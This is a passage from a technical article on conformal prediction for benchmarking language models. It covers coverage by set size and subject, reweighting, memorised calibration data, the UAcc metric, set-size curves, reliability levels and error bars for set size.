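Kumar and colleagues found that coverage was fairly consistent across set sizes in most subjects. It varied more in the *SConU* experiments, where Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions, with a target coverage of 66%. Coverage was 65.7% for sets of one answer, 72.0% for sets of two and 89.4% for sets of three. The last figure is uncertain because its standard deviation between splits was almost 19 percentage points.

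A set that includes every option always contains the right answer, so full sets raise overall coverage. If 20% of sets are full and overall coverage is 90%, coverage on the others is only (0.90 − 0.20)/0.80 = 87.5%. An empty set never contains the right answer, so leaving empty sets out overstates coverage.

Papers sometimes report only the highest miss rate across set sizes. This figure tends to be too high because it is the worst of several noisy results. It can also include a margin for noise. For Qwen2.5-14B, *SConU* reports 35.8%, which is the average miss rate for sets of one answer (34.3%) plus one standard deviation across splits.

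Coverage can be equal at every set size and still differ between subjects. Suppose a model gives one-answer sets for every question in two subjects with the same number of questions, and coverage is 98% in one subject and 82% in the other. Coverage at size one is then 90%, and the difference is visible only if coverage is calculated separately for each subject.

### Why no method can promise 90% on every question

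Ideally, the prediction set for each individual question would contain the right answer with 90% probability. Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee this only by returning nearly useless sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk for this impossibility result.

Take a question so rare that it almost never appears among the calibration questions. Its right answer could be A, B, C or D, and the calibration questions would look the same in all four cases. The procedure must therefore treat the question in the same way whichever answer is right. To promise 90% coverage in all four cases, it has to include each option at least 90% of the time. The average set size is then at least

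$$4 \times 0.9 = 3.6 ,$$

which is the size for a model that guesses. Nearly every free-form question that a user writes is rare in this sense.

Useful sets therefore require either guaranteeing coverage for only a limited number of groups, each with its own calibration questions, or assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate and using APS with its random draw.

### What the partial remedies cost

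Setting a separate threshold for each group gives each group its own coverage guarantee, provided the evaluator knows which group a new question belongs to. In the opening example, separate thresholds lower coverage on the easy questions and raise it on the hard ones, so both are at 90%. The average set size rises from 1.50 to 1.90, as with APS.

With real models, separate thresholds don't always make the sets larger. When Ye and colleagues replaced one threshold per task with a shared threshold, the sets became larger. One possible reason is that the models' probabilities weren't comparable across tasks, though APS and unequal coverage may also have contributed.

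Setting a separate threshold for each group always leaves fewer calibration questions per threshold. Splitting 5,000 calibration questions evenly among 50 subjects leaves 100 for each, and the standard deviation of a threshold's true coverage rises from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A group with fewer than nine questions has no finite threshold at a 90% target.

Reweighting is an option when the mix of questions changes. Each calibration question gets a weight $w_i$, equal to how common its kind is among the new questions divided by how common it is among the calibration questions. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

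$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Big) ,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the right answer to calibration question $i$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the new question's weight. If the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 80%, easy questions get a weight of 0.4 and hard ones 1.6. The table shows the results for the example, with ties broken at random.

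| Share of hard questions | Method | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Overall coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One threshold | 98% | 82% | 90% | 1.50 |
| 50% | Threshold per group | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.90 |
| 80% | Original threshold | 98% | 82% | 85.2% | 1.80 |
| 80% | Reweighted threshold | 98% | 88% | 90% | 2.33 |
| 80% | Threshold per group | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.49 |

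Reweighting restores average coverage but leaves coverage on the hard questions below 90%. It also makes the threshold less precise, because a few questions count for more. In this example, 1,000 calibration questions give about as much precision as 735 equally weighted ones. The loss of precision is much greater if only a handful of the calibration questions resemble the new ones, and reweighting can't help if none do.

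The weights must also be accurate, and the model must behave the same way on questions of the same kind. *Beyond Surface Statistics* argues that such weights are hard to derive for language models, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether a model will be equally reliable on two questions.

Filtering needs no labelled questions from the new subject and can make the sets smaller. But it leaves some questions unanswered, so a coverage figure after filtering means little without the share of questions that passed.

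### Calibration questions that the model has already seen

Training data can cause the same problem as a change of subject. If a model saw the calibration questions and their answers in training, it may give the right options higher probabilities than it would on new questions. The threshold is then too strict for new questions.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model has memorised a share $c$ of the calibration questions and always gives their right answers a probability near 1. The other calibration questions are like the new ones. The threshold allows misses on a share $\alpha$ of all calibration questions, and all of these misses fall among the questions that the model hasn't memorised. Coverage on new questions is therefore about

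$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{1-c} .$$

At a 90% target, coverage on new questions falls to 87.5% if the model has memorised 20% of the calibration questions, and to 80% if it has memorised half.

A benchmark split at random wouldn't reveal this, because the model would have memorised the same share of test questions as calibration questions. Measured coverage would stay at 90%, but the average set size would be too small.

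This is an inference, not a measured result. Kumar and colleagues, Testoni and Calixto, and both groups that used MMLU-Pro calibrated on published questions, and none of them compared coverage on those questions with coverage on newly written ones. Llama-3.1-70B may have memorised more of the validation questions than of the test questions, which could explain its shortfall on the medical questions. But the other two models in that comparison are also built on Llama models and had no shortfall, which makes this explanation less likely.

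A direct test would use questions written after the model's training ended. The evaluator would set one threshold on older public questions and another on half of the new questions, then compare the coverage each threshold gives on the other half. The old and new questions would have to be equally difficult, because otherwise a difference in coverage could come from difficulty as well as memorisation.

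### When coverage tests the model

Coverage can differ between models when the evaluator fixes the threshold first and then tests it on questions from a different source. Low coverage is a sign that a model's prediction sets can't be trusted on the new questions, but it doesn't show that the model is overconfident.

When test questions are harder than calibration questions, LAC coverage alone can make an overconfident model look better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose an evaluator calibrates only on the easy questions from the opening example and tests only on the hard ones. The LAC cut-off is 0.98, so every set for a hard question is empty and coverage is 0%, although the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A second model is equally accurate but gives its first choice a probability of 0.98 on the hard questions too. Its first choice enters 92% of the sets and is right 42%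 of the time, so its coverage is 39%.

APS with its random draw reverses the ranking. On the hard questions, the calibrated model has 90% coverage with an average of 2.89 options per set, and the overconfident model still has 39%. Under this score, a model keeps its coverage on a harder subject if its probabilities become less certain by the right amount, so coverage on that subject tests the model's reliability. Under LAC, the evaluator has to count empty sets separately from sets that contain only wrong answers.

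The test needs labelled questions from the new subject. Using them to set a new threshold would make the sets more dependable for users, but it would also bring every model's coverage back to about 90%, so the coverage figures would no longer show the difference between the models.

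## How should accuracy, set size and coverage be reported together?

Accuracy, set size and coverage can rank models differently. For example, the more accurate of two models may also have larger prediction sets. Some researchers combine the numbers into one score, while others hold one fixed and compare the rest. Model 1 and Model 2 from earlier are useful for comparing these approaches. Both are 70% accurate on four-option questions, but their sets average 1.4 and 3.0 options, respectively, at a 90% coverage target.

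### Dividing accuracy by set size

In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues combined accuracy and set size into a score called uncertainty-aware accuracy, or UAcc. On questions with $K$ options,

$$\text{UAcc} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{set size}} \times \sqrt{K} .$$

The metrics in the published version leave it out.

Model 1 has a UAcc of 0.70/1.4 × 2 = 100%, and Model 2 has a UAcc of 0.70/3.0 × 2 ≈ 47%. The factor $\sqrt{K}$ lets UAcc exceed accuracy when the sets are small, but it doesn't change how models rank on the same test.

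Because UAcc divides accuracy by average set size, halving the set size raises the score as much as doubling accuracy. If Model 2's average set shrank by 0.3 options, its UAcc would rise as much as if its accuracy had gone from 70% to 78%. For Model 1, the same reduction would count as much as a rise from 70% to 89%. Ye and colleagues explain the factor $\sqrt{K}$ but give no reason for weighing set size against accuracy in this way. The weighting doesn't match any obvious use of the sets. Someone who acts on the first answer gains nothing from smaller sets, and someone who checks every option saves the same amount of work from each option removed, however large the set.

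UAcc also doesn't include coverage. At a 70% coverage target, both models have sets of one option and a UAcc of 140%. Model 2's score therefore triples when the evaluator lowers the target from 90% to 70%, although the model hasn't changed.

In the published averages, Llama-2-13B has higher accuracy than Qwen-7B (60.4% against 59.9%) and smaller sets (2.56 against 2.63), but a lower UAcc (61.1% against 64.3%). Ye and colleagues calculate UAcc for each task before averaging, which gives extra weight to tasks with small sets. Qwen-7B's UAcc of 118% on reading comprehension makes up for its 27% on summarisation.

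"Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification" presents UAcc as a more nuanced measure because it can widen or narrow the gap between two models. For example, Qwen-14B's lead over Yi-6B on question answering grows from 12% in accuracy to 28% in UAcc. But set size and accuracy rank the models in this benchmark almost identically, so UAcc largely counts the same advantage twice.

### Plotting set size against coverage

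Evaluators can plot average set size against coverage without deciding how much increase in set size a gain in coverage is worth. They set a threshold for each of several coverage targets using the same stored scores, so the curve requires no further runs of the model.

When two models' curves cross, which model has the smaller sets depends on the target coverage. Suppose Model 4 assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two options on every question. Model 5 assigns probability 1 to one option on half the questions, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 to four options on the other half. Both models are calibrated and 80% accurate. With ties broken at random, their LAC sets have these average sizes.

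| Target coverage | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 2.30 |

The curves cross at a coverage target of about 97%. Below that, Model 5 needs fewer options because one is enough for half the questions. On the rest, it sometimes gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05. Higher targets require including such options, which makes its sets much larger, while Model 4 never needs more than two options.

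Which of the two models is more certain depends on the target miss rate $\alpha$. A user who can accept misses on 10% of questions should prefer Model 5, and one who can accept only 1% should prefer Model 4. Reporting only $\alpha = 0.1$ would hide this, and an evaluator who chose $\alpha$ after seeing the results could put either model first. Evaluators should therefore set the main target to the miss rate that the intended use allows, and report the curve beside it to show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

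Plotting set size against empirical coverage is safer than plotting it against target coverage, because some procedures exceed their target. For example, Qwen-14B's APS sets on commonsense inference average 3.03 options and have a 90% target, but they contain the correct answer 99% of the time, so they belong at 99% on the graph.

### Fixing the size and reporting coverage

Readers can also use the curve to find how often sets of a given size contain the right answer. The simplest version is top-$k$ accuracy, the share of questions on which the right answer is among the model's $k$ most likely options. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy. Top-$k$ accuracy needs no calibration questions and suits an application with room for a fixed number of suggestions.

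Top-2 accuracy is 100% for both Model 1 and Model 3, which always gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Top-$k$ accuracy doesn't show the difference in their set sizes because it uses the same number of options for every question. An evaluator can instead fix the average size and let individual sets vary. With an average of 1.4 options, coverage is 90% for Model 1, 82% for Model 3 and 74% for Model 2.

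*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) lets the user limit the size of the prediction set for each question. A doctor might allow a longer list of diagnoses for an unusual patient than for a common complaint. The method then works out the miss rate that the limit implies.

Ordinary conformal prediction can't do this, because its guarantee requires the user to fix $\alpha$ before seeing the data. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compare each candidate's score with an average instead of using ranks. For a candidate $y$ with score $s(y)$ and calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they compute

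$$E_y = \frac{s(y)}{\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + s(y)\right)} .$$

For the right answer, exchangeability makes the expected value of this ratio 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio is then at least $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the set of all candidates with ratios below $1/\alpha$ has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. For each question, the method picks the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the set within the limit. Coverage is then approximately at least one minus the average of these $\alpha$ values, and the approximation is good when the values vary little. The method estimates that average by treating each calibration question in turn as a new question.

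The guaranteed coverage can be far below the true coverage. In the second question of the first section's worked example, the options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.05, and the limit is two options. Under LAC, the third option has a ratio of 2.15, so leaving it out requires an $\alpha$ of at least 1/2.15, or 0.46. With the score $-\ln p$, the minimum $\alpha$ is 0.33. LAC does worse because its scores can't exceed 1, which limits how far a bad option's score can be above the average. For Model 1 with a limit of two options and many calibration questions, LAC guarantees only 70% coverage, while the true coverage is 100%. An evaluator who has labelled test questions and only wants to compare models should measure coverage at the chosen size directly.

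### The reliability level

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, fixes the size at one and reports a "reliability level" for systems that return only text. The evaluator samples ten answers to each calibration question, merges those that mean the same and ranks them by frequency. The score $s_i$ is the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 when the most frequent answer is right. With $n$ calibration questions,

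$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le 1\}}{n+1} .$$

This level is nearly the same as accuracy, although the abstract distinguishes the two. It is the number of questions on which the most frequent answer is right, divided by $n+1$. Dividing by $n$ instead would give that answer's accuracy, which is slightly higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's level of 94.6% corresponds to 474 right answers out of 500, or 94.8%. The level can differ more from the accuracy of a single sampled answer, because taking the most frequent of ten answers removes some occasional mistakes.

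The table gives the levels for five models. The last two columns show set size and coverage at a 90% target when sets can hold more than one answer. The coverage figures are calculated from two numbers that Mouzouni reports, the share of questions with a right answer among the samples and the coverage on those questions.

| Model | Level, GSM8K | Level, MMLU | Set size, MMLU | Coverage, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
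| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 83.4% | 1.11 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.0% | 81.6% | 1.12 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 89.8% | 66.5% | 1.17 | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.4% | 66.7% | 1.12 | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 93.8% | 77.8% | 1.32 | 83% |

On MMLU, the level separates the models much better than set size does. Llama 4 Maverick has smaller sets than Mistral Small although its level is 11 points lower, so a table with only set size would rank the weaker model higher. Maverick's sets also contain the right answer less often, because all 20 of its sampled answers were wrong on a quarter of the questions.

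Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right on new questions, with a gap of at most $1/(n+1)$, or 0.2 points for 500 questions. This holds on average over many batches of calibration questions, but the level from a single batch of 500 has a standard deviation of about one point when the true rate is 95%, and two points when it is 67%. On MMLU, GPT-4.1's level was 83.4%, but its most frequent answer was right on only 79.8% of the test questions. Chance can explain both that difference and GPT-4.1-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. With Mouzouni's suggested minimum of 50 spot checks, the standard deviation at a true rate of 90% would be about four points.

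The level is useful if readers read it as the accuracy of the most frequent answer and see an interval beside it. For 474 correct answers out of 500, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 92.5% to 96.4%.

### What other measures show on the same models

Several older measures also go beyond accuracy. Proper scoring rules, such as log loss and the Brier score, are penalties that a model minimises on average by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A risk curve for selective answering plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered, with the model answering those it is most confident about first.

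The table applies them, along with expected calibration error, to the models with 70% accuracy. The third row is the version of Model 2 that assigns its first choice a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.70.

| Model | Set size at 90% | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Error rate when answering half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0 | 30% |
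| Model 2, overconfident | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 27 points | 30% |
| Model 3 | 1.67 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 | 30% |

Log loss and the Brier score distinguish all four. They are better for a general comparison of models whose probabilities are available, and they need no calibration questions or coverage target. However, they average over uses with different needs. Model 5 has a slightly lower log loss than Model 4 (0.48 against 0.50), even though Model 4 needs fewer options at a 99% target. When probabilities are estimated from sampled answers, log loss becomes infinite if the right answer to even one question is missing from the samples, so the Brier score is more practical.

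Calibration error matters to anyone who uses a model's stated probabilities, but it is a poor measure of quality on its own, because a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have no calibration error on a balanced four-option test.

A risk curve is the right measure for a system that can decline to answer or pass a question to a person. It shows that only Model 1 can identify its doubtful answers. It can't distinguish Model 2 from Model 3, because it doesn't measure where the right answer ranks when the first choice is wrong. Set size shows that difference, so it is most useful when a person will go through a shortlist or a second step will choose from it.

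### Error bars for set size

Average set size varies by chance because the test questions and the calibration questions, which determine the threshold, are both samples. For a fixed threshold, only the sampling of test questions matters. If set sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 options, the average over 5,000 test questions has a standard error of 0.007. A comparison between models should also account for the sampling of calibration questions, usually by repeating the random split between calibration and test questions many times.

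Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, replace the repeated splits with a formula. An option enters the set if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores are below its own score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a right answer's score is below $r$. The number of calibration scores below $r$ then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected set size is

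$$E\,|C(X)| = \sum_{y} E\Big[ P\big( \text{Bin}(n, F(s(X,y))) \le k-1 \big) \Big] .$$

With 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, an option whose score is above 85% of right-answer scores has an 89% chance of entering the set. If its score is above 95% of them, the chance is 10%. To estimate the average set size, the evaluator estimates $F$ from one batch of labelled questions, adds up these chances over each question's options, and averages the totals over the questions. The evaluator can use the same batch to estimate the average set size for other targets and other numbers of calibration questions.

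To get an interval, Dhillon and colleagues move the estimate of $F$ up and down by

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled questions and $1-\gamma$ is the confidence level. At 90% confidence, $\Delta$ is 5.5 percentage points for 500 questions and 1.7 points for 5,000. If the next options to enter have probabilities near 0.1, a shift of 1.7 points changes the average size by about 0.17 options. Such an interval is too wide to separate models whose sizes differ by a few hundredths.

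For classification, the paper proves this interval for a simple score that is 0 for the model's first choice and 1 for every other option. With LAC or APS, the method must also estimate the distribution of the options' scores, and the authors warn that the result may not be a valid confidence interval. The method worked well in their tests, which used random forests (a standard type of classifier) and 1,000 random splits. For recognising 26 letters with APS, the formula and repeated splits both gave an average set size of 2.49, and the average interval was 2.26 to 2.77.

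To compare two models, an evaluator can resample the questions with replacement, repeat calibration and testing for each model on the same resampled questions, and report an interval for the difference in set size. Using the same questions usually narrows this interval because questions that are hard for both models affect both set sizes together. All copies of a resampled question should go into either the calibration set or the test set, not both.

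### What to state with a set size

The table lists what a report needs to state for its set sizes to be comparable, with examples of how much each item can matter.

| Item | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Target coverage | In the first worked example, raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the size from 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Nonconformity score, and whether APS uses the random draw | Qwen-14B on commonsense inference has sizes of 1.01 under LAC and 3.03 under APS |
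| Number of options, including any that are never right | Llama-3 8B on MMLU goes from 2.56 with 4 options to 7.69 with 15 |
| Prompts, and how the results are averaged | Changing the prompt moved sizes by 0.06 to 0.15 in four large models |
| Number of calibration and test questions | The standard deviation of true coverage is 4.1 points with 50 calibration questions and 0.4 with 5,000 |
| Rule for empty sets | Filling one empty set in five raises the size from 1.2 to 1.4 |
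| Empirical coverage | Llama 4 Maverick's smaller sets on MMLU have 74% coverage, against 83% for Mistral Small |
| Error bars that include calibration noise | A gap of 0.04 options can be due to chance |

Each score needs its own row of results, with a note of which questions its coverage figure includes. Mouzouni gives GPT-4.1's coverage on MMLU as 83.8% in the main results and 98.0% in a comparison of scores, with the same target and number of samples. Leaving out questions with no right answer among the samples would produce a difference of about this size.

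Accuracy should appear in the same table as set size and coverage, measured with the same prompts and test questions. If the evaluator also publishes the option probabilities and correct answer for every question, other researchers can recalculate set size and coverage for a different coverage target, score or rule for empty sets without running the models again.
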